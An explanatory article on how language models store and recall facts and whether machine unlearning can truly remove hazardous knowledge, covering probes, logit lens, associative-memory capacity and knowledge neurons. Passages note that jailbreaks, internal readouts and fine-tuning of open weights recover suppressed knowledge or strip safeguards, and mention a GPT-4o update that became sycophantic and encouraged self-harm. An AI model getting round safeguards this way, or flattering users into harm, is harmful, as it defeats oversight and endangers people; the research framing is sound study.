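# How language models store and recall facts, and whether hazardous knowledge can be removed

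## Facts in a transformer and what removing one would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and it picks up facts in the process. Given the words "The capital of France is", any current model continues with "Paris". Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, here (France, capital, Paris). Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, to improve its predictions, and whatever makes "Paris" the likely next word is somewhere among those weights.

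Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, investigate how models store facts. This also matters in practice because developers sometimes want to remove a fact, such as personal data or information that could help someone make a weapon. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Whether an attempt has worked depends on what "loses" means. Researchers have used the word both for a model that stops giving the answer and for one whose weights hold no trace of it.

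### One prompt, from words to prediction

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Short common words tend to be one token each, while "Colosseum" takes four in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *PatchLens*. Suppose the example prompt has five tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) learned for that token in training. A stack of layers then revises the five vectors, one per position. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

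Each layer has two parts. Attention, which consists of several parallel units or "heads", lets a position draw on the vectors at earlier positions as well as on its own. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately, through one wide hidden layer. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. For the MLP layer, the update rule in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) is

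h ← h + MLP(h)

where h is the vector at one position. The running total at a position is the residual stream. This picture of a transformer, as many parts that communicate through one shared sum, comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model does this at all five positions, but the next word comes from the last one, at "is". To write more than one token, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

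In "The capital of France is", "France" is the fourth token, but the model makes its prediction from the fifth, "is", whose embedding contains no information about France. Only attention moves information between positions, so some attention head must bring over either the country's identity or something that earlier layers have already derived from it, such as its capital. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so the position of "France" can use information from "The capital of" but not from "is".

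"Paris" is also nowhere in the prompt. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, a run has only the prompt and the weights to work from, so the link from France to Paris must come from the weights. The weights stay the same for every prompt, while activations are vectors that the model computes afresh for each one. In a model of Gaperon's size, five tokens passing through 32 layers produce 160 such vectors, or about 655,000 numbers. The distinction matters for unlearning because a claim that a fact is gone is about the weights, but the common tools for looking inside a model measure activations.

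### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a logistic regression, P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW), where x is one activation vector, W is a learned list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To test whether a model represents that a country is in Europe, a researcher would collect activations from prompts about many countries, fit W on some and test it on the others. High accuracy means that a linear classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the model itself may not use it.

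A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) discusses RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous prompts but not on others. Probes score poorly on RMU models. However, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, can extract the knowledge, so it was still in the weights.

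The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, as if it came from the final layer, to produce a ranked list of tokens. It needs no training. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. That state depends only on the words up to "Tower", because attention cannot use later tokens. The readout is approximate. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The tuned lens refines the method by learning a correction before the projection. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that readouts of this kind have recovered facts that a model was instructed not to reveal, which suggests that a model's output can differ greatly from the information it contains.

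Activation patching tests cause and effect using three runs of the model. The first run uses a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris". The second uses a target prompt that differs as little as possible, "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third repeats the target prompt, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the source run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the information was elsewhere. Researchers repeat the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts to trace how a fact reaches the output. However, a successful patch does not by itself show which weights produced the activation, because the activation was copied from another run.

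### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger propose a definition of removal based directly on the model's weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the trained weights. An unlearning method removes this fact if, after the same method is applied to both models, their weights no longer differ in any predictable way. Any remaining differences come from chance in training, not from the year.

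Formally, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after training, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, that uncertainty is one bit. If the weights settle the year, the mutual information is the full bit. If it is zero, a person with every weight in hand and unlimited computing power could do no better than toss a coin. Values in between are possible: the weights may favour 1948 without settling the matter. The definition makes no allowance for how hard the reading is, and this makes it far stricter than the failure of any particular probe or prompt.

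In suppression, by contrast, the answer no longer appears in ordinary use, but the weights still contain it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a toy example with a single weight, which is also the model's output. The secret Y is +1 or −1. The weight starts at zero, and one training step on the secret, with a step size of 0.1, moves it to +0.1 or −0.1. Each later step on harmless data, where the correct output is 0, shrinks the weight by a tenth. After fifty of these steps its size is about 0.0005, and a user who sees a rounded output learns nothing. The weight's sign still gives the secret exactly, so the mutual information between the weight and the secret is still one full bit.

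A model that has really lost the year will still pick 1948 half the time if it has to choose between two years, and over many such questions it should score about 50%. A score far below that would suggest that the model still has information about the right answers, since it would need that information to avoid them so often.

Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. For example, anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not 1949. The capital of France would be a poor test, because a model that had lost every sentence stating the fact could still infer it from what it knows about embassies, ministries and presidential addresses. The mutual information is also hard to compute for a real model, since this would take many training runs with different answers, so Deeb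 and Roger estimate it by retraining the model on some of the supposedly lost facts and testing it on the others.

A much weaker standard requires only that the model not output the answer. Methods with this aim can act on the prompt, the hidden activations or the final logits. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, presents them as the pragmatic option, since true removal often means changing all the weights and may damage the model. Suppressing the output is enough for some purposes but not for others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a request to delete personal data under European privacy law may not concern the model's outputs at all.

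Privacy law is also where the remaining standard comes from. If a person withdraws their data, the obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch without it. Bogen and colleagues note that the field often calls this the "gold standard", and that its cost is often prohibitive for today's largest models. Cheaper methods therefore try to turn the existing model into something like the one that retraining would have given, the reference model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal version. Let D be the training data, S the forget set (the part to be lost), A the training algorithm and U the unlearning method. Then for every set R of possible weight settings,

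Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether the developer had retrained the model or only modified it.

A model can meet this standard perfectly and still answer the question. If you delete one encyclopedia page on France and retrain, the new model will still produce "Paris", because thousands of other pages support it. The result depends on how much the deleted example contributed, which Triantafillou and colleagues measure with a memorization score: the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score is presumably near zero for a page on the French capital, but it could be close to one for an obscure person's birthday that appears on only one page.

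They propose separate names for two goals that had shared one. Untraining reverses the effect of training on the specific examples in S, and its reference model is A(D∖S). Unlearning aims to remove the whole concept or behaviour that those examples are drawn from, and its reference model is A(D∖S^full), where S^full is everything in the training data that shows the concept. They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model misclassifies only the star, because it still has plenty of other circles to learn from. After unlearning, it fails on both circles and stars.

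By this distinction, removing hazardous knowledge is an unlearning problem. Removing the influence of a few dozen documents about a pathogen achieves little if the model learned the same things from other documents. But S^full may be impossible to list, because researchers often work with large pretrained models whose training data they do not control. The examples in their forget set may never have been part of that data.

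If S^full contains every text that bears on the answer, a method that meets the reference-model standard also meets the mutual-information standard, because a model trained without those texts cannot depend on the answer. But a method can bring the mutual information to zero without matching the reference model. Setting every weight to zero, for example, would remove the year in which the WHO began along with everything else. Any serious test of removal therefore needs a retain set, the knowledge that the model is supposed to keep.

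### Why open weights raise the stakes

Suppression can be quite effective for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can filter prompts and outputs, watch for misuse, and fix problems as they are found. In 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April update had made it sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. That model had more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not roll it back in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats such releases as irreversible, since hosting sites can take a model down but cannot delete the copies that people have already saved.

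Anyone who holds the weights can switch off external filters and train the model further. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only hope to make this laborious. It often takes little effort when developers added the protection after the main training, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). A standard based only on ordinary outputs therefore gives almost no assurance against someone who holds the weights. To account for this when assessing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They judged the release by the result, which fell short of the company's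 closed o3 model (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, August 2025).

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months. If that pattern holds, a hazardous capability that appears behind a company's filters this winter will be available to download without those filters before the end of next year.

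If knowledge were removed from a model, an attacker would have to find it elsewhere and train the model on it, whereas suppressed knowledge is still in the model's weights and further training only has to make the model reveal it. Having to find the information is a real obstacle when it is rare, but a small one when it is in a library. Rosati and colleagues prove that even zero mutual information at release does not guarantee that relearning will be slow.

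## How a weight matrix can store associations, and how many

Computer memory normally works by address. A program reads whatever is stored at a given location and deletes a record by clearing that location. An associative memory works by content instead. Given one vector, the key, it returns another, the value, that was paired with it earlier. All the pairs are stored in the same numbers, so none has a location of its own. Any weight matrix in a transformer could serve as such a memory, since a matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. How many facts a matrix can hold, and whether anyone can remove one, depend on how much the stored pairs interfere with one another.

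### Storing pairs as a sum

The basic scheme is decades older than language models. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored a pair by multiplying every component of the value by every component of the key and adding the products to the entries of a matrix. If eᵢ is the key of fact i and uᵢ is its value, the full store is

W = Σᵢ uᵢeᵢᵀ

Each term uᵢeᵢᵀ, called an outer product, is a whole matrix, so a new fact changes practically every entry. To recall fact j, multiply W by its key:

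Weⱼ = uⱼ(eⱼᵀeⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ(eᵢᵀeⱼ)

If the keys have length 1, the first part is the value of fact j. The second part is the sum of all the other stored values, each scaled by how closely its key resembles the cue. Kohonen called this crosstalk. It disappears when the keys are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), but a d-dimensional space has room for only d such keys.

Kohonen's store also tolerates damage. In one simulation, he superimposed two patterns on a grid of 140 elements, using only 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. A cue that resembled one of the patterns still brought most of it back. Zeroing part of such a matrix may therefore not delete a pattern, because the rest may be enough to recall it.

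Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recovers an entire memory from any large enough part of it by repeatedly updating its state until it settles on a stored pattern. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* gives its capacity as only 0.138d patterns for vectors of d numbers, or about 565 when d is 4,096. A language model has an easier task, which greatly raises the capacity. It only has to give the right token a higher score than every other token, rather than reproduce a stored vector exactly.

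### A store with three capitals

Suppose that a store holds three capitals and that its keys have two numbers each: Peru is (1, 0), Italy is (0, 1) and France is (0.6, 0.8). The values for Lima, Rome and Paris are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The inner product of France's key with Peru's is 0.6, and with Italy's it is 0.8. The cue "France" therefore returns

0.6 Lima + 0.8 Rome + 1 Paris

Paris has the highest score, by 0.2, and the recall succeeds despite a good deal of cross-talk.

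Subtracting its outer product, Paris times France's key, deletes the fact. This leaves exactly the matrix that would have resulted if nobody had ever stored France, so the deletion meets both the mutual-information standard and the reference-model standard. However, the store still responds to the cue, now returning 0.6 Lima + 0.8 Rome, so the top answer is Rome.

Now suppose someone subtracts only a quarter of the outer product. The score for Paris falls to 0.75, just below Rome's 0.8, so the top answer is again Rome. For all three cues, this store gives the same top answers as the one from which France was fully removed, although three quarters of the Paris term is still in the matrix. The full scores would reveal this suppression.

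### How many associations fit

The example already holds more facts than it has dimensions, because recall still works with some cross-talk. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) derives how many facts a matrix can store this way when the keys and values are random vectors of length 1.

A rough calculation gives the right order of magnitude for the number of facts a matrix can store. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions usually have an inner product of about 1/√d in size, with a random sign. All but two of the stored facts each change a wrong answer's score by the product of two such numbers, or about 1/d. The other two each change it by about 1/√d, which is still small. Because the signs are random, the contributions from F facts add up to roughly √F/d rather than F/d. The correct answer scores about 1, so recall works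 until F approaches d², where √F/d approaches 1.

Nichani and colleagues prove that the sum of outer products reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, d² is nearly 17 million, whereas orthogonal keys would allow only 4,096 facts. The result requires each value to belong to only one key. If many keys share a value, as many people share a birthplace, the capacity of a purely linear store can fall to about d. A single step of gradient descent on a simple objective produces this sum of outer products. When the researchers trained linear stores of different sizes, the number of pairs each could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew as the theory predicts.

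An MLP can hold more than d² facts if it is wide enough. With m hidden neurons it has about 2md weights, and Nichani and colleagues show that it can store about md associations, again up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the hidden layer in effect raises the similarity between two keys to a power. Squaring the similarities in the store of capitals would turn the response to "France" into 0.36 Lima + 0.64 Rome + 1 Paris. Paris's lead over Rome grows from 0.2 to 0.36 because squaring shrinks the cross-talk and leaves the correct term at 1.

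This efficiency depends on superposition, which means that facts share neurons and dimensions. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses a store without superposition, in which embeddings are orthogonal and each possible pairing of a subject with an answer has three neurons of its own. Deletion would be easy, since switching off three neurons breaks one link and leaves the answers to all other facts intact. But with 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, this design needs three million neurons to hold 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues note that non-orthogonal embeddings would reduce the number of parameters to nearly the number of facts.

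The same mathematics applies to attention. Nichani and colleagues study a task in which the subject and the relation are two tokens hidden among irrelevant ones, and they give two solutions for a one-layer transformer. In one, attention picks out "France" and "capital" and passes on the sum of their vectors, which the MLP maps to "Paris". The other has no MLP. Its value and output matrices, which determine what an attention head passes on from the tokens it selects, map "France" to the sum of all answers about France and "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Only Paris is in both sums, so it gets the highest score. In experiments with 1,024 facts, trained models could have fewer MLP parameters and more attention parameters, or the reverse, and still be close to 100% accurate, provided that attention had enough parameters to find the relevant tokens. Limits on capacity therefore don't force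 a model to store facts in its MLP layers, and anyone who tries to remove a fact by changing only those layers needs separate evidence that attention holds no copy.

Training may not find good weights even when they are proven to exist. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), Vural, Bietti and colleagues analysed a training procedure with three gradient steps on a similar task. For short texts, it reaches the optimal capacity with about as few examples as possible. For longer texts, it needs either larger embeddings, which waste capacity, or more data, so packing facts more tightly makes them harder to learn.

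The order in which a model learns also matters for tests of deletion. Nichani and colleagues found a stage in training a simplified transformer when it had learned which answers go with a relation but not which subject each answer belongs to. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random capital. A model that has lost only the link from France to Paris might do the same, so the chance level for a test would be one in the number of capitals, not one in the size of the vocabulary.

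### Bits per parameter

A counting argument limits every possible design. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a short version. A model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings. If each of F facts can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and each set needs a setting of its own. Hence

bW ≥ F log₂V

A million facts with 1,024 possible answers each need at least ten million bits, however cleverly the model arranges them.

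Trained models come fairly close to this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained transformers on invented biographies containing a known amount of information. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, even models without any MLP layers came close to 2 bits, which fits the finding that attention can store facts too. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise from, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused.

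One figure measures factual content and the other measures raw memorised data, but they agree on the order of magnitude. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. A fact with a million possible answers takes about 20 bits, so a thousand such facts take up the equivalent of 10,000 parameters, a tiny share of the model. Because of superposition, the facts need not be stored in any particular 10,000 weights.

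### Signal, cross-talk and the margin

The lead of the right answer over a rival is its margin, and Garcia and colleagues use it to explain when a stored fact is usable. Let K(e, e′) be the similarity of two keys as the memory computes it: the inner product for a plain matrix, or something like its square for an MLP. The margin of fact i over a rival value uⱼ is then

γᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢ − uⱼ, uᵢ⟩K(eᵢ, eᵢ) + Σₜ≠ᵢ ⟨uᵢ − uⱼ, uₜ⟩K(eₜ, eᵢ)

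where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The first part is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. For Paris against Rome, the signal is 1 and the cross-talk is −0.8, which leaves the margin of 0.2. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin in an MLP of their design is at least

1 − C√(F log F / md)

with C a constant. The margin shrinks as facts are added and grows with the size of the MLP. It stays positive as long as md is at least of the order of F log F, and this matches the limit from the counting argument.

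A positive margin is enough only if the cue is exact. In a transformer, the MLP receives its cue from attention, which mixes in some information from other tokens. In the capitals example, if the cue for France turns more than about 18 degrees towards Italy's key, the answer changes to Rome. Garcia and colleagues tested this effect with 2,048 facts in 128 dimensions. They trained an attention layer to find the relevant token among irrelevant ones, froze it, and inserted separately trained MLPs of 16 to 256 neurons. An MLP on its own recalled every fact once its smallest margin rose above zero, but the complete transformer made errors until that margin was clearly larger. In a later experiment with books and their authors, one MLP classified every fact correctly by itself but was only about 90% accurate inside the transformer.

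Deletion can make a fact unusable in a transformer even though the fact's margin at the exact key is still positive. A cue closer to that key would recover the fact.

The number of parameters an MLP needs to store facts also depends on how the vectors are arranged. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, defines a measure of how easily each value can be told apart from its closest rival. This measure predicts the number of parameters needed with an R² above 97%. When values crowd together in a few directions, rescaling the space to spread them out reduced the number of parameters in the constructed MLPs by a factor of up to 32. Embeddings in a real model are learned, not random, and may encode how entities are related.

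Garcia and colleagues checked their formulas on vectors from a real model, Qwen3-0.6B. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in its middle layer, then built new MLPs to store random input–output pairs as if they were facts. Margins and capacity followed the predicted curves. This supports the theory for vectors with realistic geometry, but the pairs came from ordinary token positions and were not facts about the world. The best constructed MLPs also need 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same number of random facts, so gradient descent evidently finds arrangements that the formulas don't yet capture.

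### Every MLP as a sum over facts

Kohonen's memory is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together. The central theorem of Garcia and colleagues is that a trained MLP's behaviour can also be written as a list of outer products, even though nobody wrote its weights that way.

Let φ(x) be the m hidden activations, or features, that the MLP computes from an input x, and let B be its last matrix, so that MLP(x) = Bφ(x). Choose F inputs x₁, …, x_F and call the MLP's outputs for them y₁, …, y_F. Measure how the features vary together with the matrix

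Σ̂ = (1/F) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

and define the similarity of two inputs as K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ(z). The inverse of Σ̂ corrects for features that are large or that duplicate each other, a step known as whitening. Then, for every input z,

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢK(xᵢ, z)

This follows because yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), so the sum (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ equals BΣ̂. Multiplying this by Σ̂⁻¹φ(z) cancels Σ̂ and leaves Bφ(z), which is the MLP's output.

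The theorem shows that an MLP can be described as an associative memory over any chosen set of facts whose input features span all m dimensions (so F must be at least m). This doesn't mean that training stored those facts one by one, since the description holds even for inputs that never occurred in training. The values in the sum are also the MLP's own outputs, including cross-talk, rather than the correct answers.

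### What the theorem implies for deletion

Even if an MLP is a sum with one term per fact, removing a fact's term does not delete the fact. The derivation below relies on the theorem and has no experimental support.

Write Pᵢⱼ = K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/F. These numbers form an F × F matrix P, which is the projection onto the m-dimensional space that the hidden features span. (Statisticians know it from linear regression as the hat matrix.) With fact i's own input as the cue, the theorem becomes

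yᵢ = Pᵢᵢyᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼyⱼ

so the other terms must add up to (1 − Pᵢᵢ)yᵢ. They point in the same direction as the fact's own term. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its dimension, here m, so Pᵢᵢ is m/F on average. With 10,000 hidden neurons and 40,000 facts, a fact's own term supplies a quarter of its output, and the terms of the other facts supply three quarters.

Removing the fact's term therefore leaves 0.75yᵢ. Every answer's score shrinks by the same factor, so the top answer stays the same unless another part of the transformer raises a rival's score enough to overtake it. Most of the output remains because 40,000 outputs computed from only 10,000 features can't all be independent. Whenever Pᵢᵢ is below 1, the features of fact i are a combination of the features of other facts, so any change to B that left all the other outputs exactly the same would leave this one the same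 too.

To bring the output for fact i to zero, one has to subtract its term 1/Pᵢᵢ times over, here four times. This shifts the output for every other fact j by

−(Pᵢⱼ/Pᵢᵢ)yᵢ

ROME, a method for editing facts, makes the same kind of change with a new answer in place of zero. Because P is a projection, the squares of the coefficients Pᵢⱼ/Pᵢᵢ add up to (1 − Pᵢᵢ)/Pᵢᵢ, which is 3 in this case. That total is spread over the 39,999 other facts, so the typical shift is small, with a coefficient a little under 0.01. Facts whose features most resemble those of the deleted fact shift the most, and those with thin margins may lose their answers.

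The three capitals illustrate the difference. If the keys themselves are the features, then m = 2, F = 3, and Pᵢᵢ for France is 0.5. The table shows the output for each cue in the full store and after three attempts to delete France.

| Cue | Full store | Original outer product subtracted | France's term in the theorem struck out | Output for France cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1 Lima + 0.6 Paris | 1 Lima | 0.82 Lima − 0.24 Rome + 0.3 Paris | 0.64 Lima − 0.48 Rome |
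| Italy | 1 Rome + 0.8 Paris | 1 Rome | −0.24 Lima + 0.68 Rome + 0.4 Paris | −0.48 Lima + 0.36 Rome |
| France | 0.6 Lima + 0.8 Rome + 1 Paris | 0.6 Lima + 0.8 Rome | 0.3 Lima + 0.4 Rome + 0.5 Paris | 0 |

Subtracting the original outer product removes Paris and leaves the other two facts with less interference. Removing the theorem's term halves the output for France, but Paris still comes first. Cancelling that output removes Paris but greatly weakens the signals for Lima and Rome. Paris also disappears from the other two rows because of the particular keys used here. In general, a zero output for one cue doesn't prove that the value is gone from the rest of the matrix.

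The clean deletion in the table was possible because the exact term added to the store was known. In training, those terms aren't recorded, and each gradient step adjusts the weights for many examples at once, by amounts that depend on what the model already predicts. The derivation covers only changes to the last matrix, with the hidden features held fixed, so a method that also changes the features, or trains the model further, could avoid the constraint. But a real fact can be recalled from many different cues and may have copies in several layers, which makes removing it harder than the formula suggests.

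When a store is additive, a fact can be deleted by subtracting it. Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, added a small "notebook" to a language model that has no attention. The notebook is a single vector of 2,048 numbers, and the model adds bound key-value pairs to it as it reads. In a test with five facts per text, recall before deletion was 82.5%. Fountzoulas then recomputed what one fact had added to the notebook and subtracted it. Recall of that fact fell to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the other four was 84.1%. Reading the notebook alone gave 3.5% for the deleted fact, so the information was gone from the store and not just overridden by the rest of the model. The result also held on texts four times as long as those used in training.

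The notebook is a working memory that fills up as the model processes text, and five facts use little of its capacity. Its keys are random vectors that never change, and the text each fact came from is still available, so anyone can recompute the exact vector to subtract. But in a language model's trained weights, the keys shift throughout training, and nobody has a list of what each document added.

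## The key-value reading of MLP layers

Deleting a fact by subtraction requires its key and its value, but a trained language model comes with no record of either. Researchers have looked for them in the weights, mostly in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each hidden neuron of an MLP is one entry in a memory. The neuron's key matches certain texts, and its value makes certain next words more likely.

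### One entry per neuron

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms, this is the same as

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ

where x is the input at one token position and the sum runs over the hidden neurons. The key kᵢ consists of neuron i's weights in the first matrix, and the value vᵢ of its weights in the second. The function f, in the original experiments, replaced negative numbers with zero. The number f(x·kᵢ) is the neuron's activation. When the input resembles the key, the activation is high and the layer adds a large multiple of the value to the residual stream.

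This formula has one term per neuron, whereas the theorem of Garcia and colleagues had one term per fact. The formula for a layer with 4,096 neurons therefore has 4,096 terms, however many facts the layer stores.

The formula only rewrites a matrix multiplication, so it holds for any MLP of this kind, even one with random weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that the same multiplication has two readings. In the first, each output number combines many inputs, and the weights describe a pattern to detect. In the second, each input number calls up a stored row of weights, and the weights contain information to retrieve. In his idealised example, the first matrix combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, and the second retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago Bulls" from it. Because both readings describe the same arithmetic, the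 case for calling the MLP a memory depends on what the keys and values of trained models turn out to be.

Most current models use gated MLPs, in which a third matrix rescales each activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) adapts the key-value formula to these layers by replacing f(x·kᵢ) with the product of two such terms. Each neuron still has one value vector, but its activation can now be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the value.

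### What trained keys and values look like

Geva, Schuster and their co-authors examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and searched the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings.

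In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, meaning mattered more. One neuron responded to ranges of time and another to television shows, though the texts that activated each neuron had no particular word in common. Deleting the last word of a text also changed the activations less in the upper layers. These results describe only what activates a neuron most strongly. They don't show what it does at the moderate activations that make up much of its activity.

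Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the output embeddings, as the logit lens does with activations, and noting the top-ranked token. They compared this token with the word that came next in the neuron's strongest trigger text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In later layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but nearly 9,000 times the rate expected from picking tokens at random. Among the 100 values with the most confident top token, 46 predicted the next word of at least one of their 50 strongest triggers.

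A single key-value pair rarely determines a layer's output. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output differed from the top token of every individual value.

Two years later Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined more than each value vector's top token. A neuron with activation mᵢ and value vector vᵢ multiplies the unnormalised probability of each word w by exp(mᵢ e_w·vᵢ), where e_w is the word's output embedding, so each value vector ranks the whole vocabulary. Annotators read the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 160 value vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, looking for themes shared by at least four tokens. One value vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee",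 "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model 55.1% of the tokens fitted a theme, against 22.7% for random vectors, and in GPT-2 37% did, against 16%. The themes appeared at every depth, including the lower layers, where the earlier comparison with next words had found almost no agreement.

The random baseline shows that people will find some theme in almost any list of words. Even after allowing for this, the values carry readable content. But drinks and pronouns are categories, and promoting city names is much less specific than storing the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

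### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for neurons tied to individual facts. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, and prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let a be a neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when the activation is z. The neuron's attribution score is

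a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

The method gradually raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the answer. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They kept only the neurons that scored highly on most paraphrases of a fact, to discard those that respond to wording. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Pairs of facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation, and almost none otherwise.

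Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method selects neurons by roughly the property that the suppression test then measures. The integral above equals P(a) − P(0), which is the drop in the answer's probability when the neuron is set to zero.

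A test on web text is more independent. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned the subject but not the answer, with a random word hidden. However, a neuron that responds whenever a city name is missing would show a similar difference. For Ireland's capital, the neurons responded strongly to sentences calling Dublin the capital and weakly to one calling it an iconic destination, so they evidently track the relation as well as the kind of word that is hidden. Showing that they track Ireland in particular would require sentences about other capitals.

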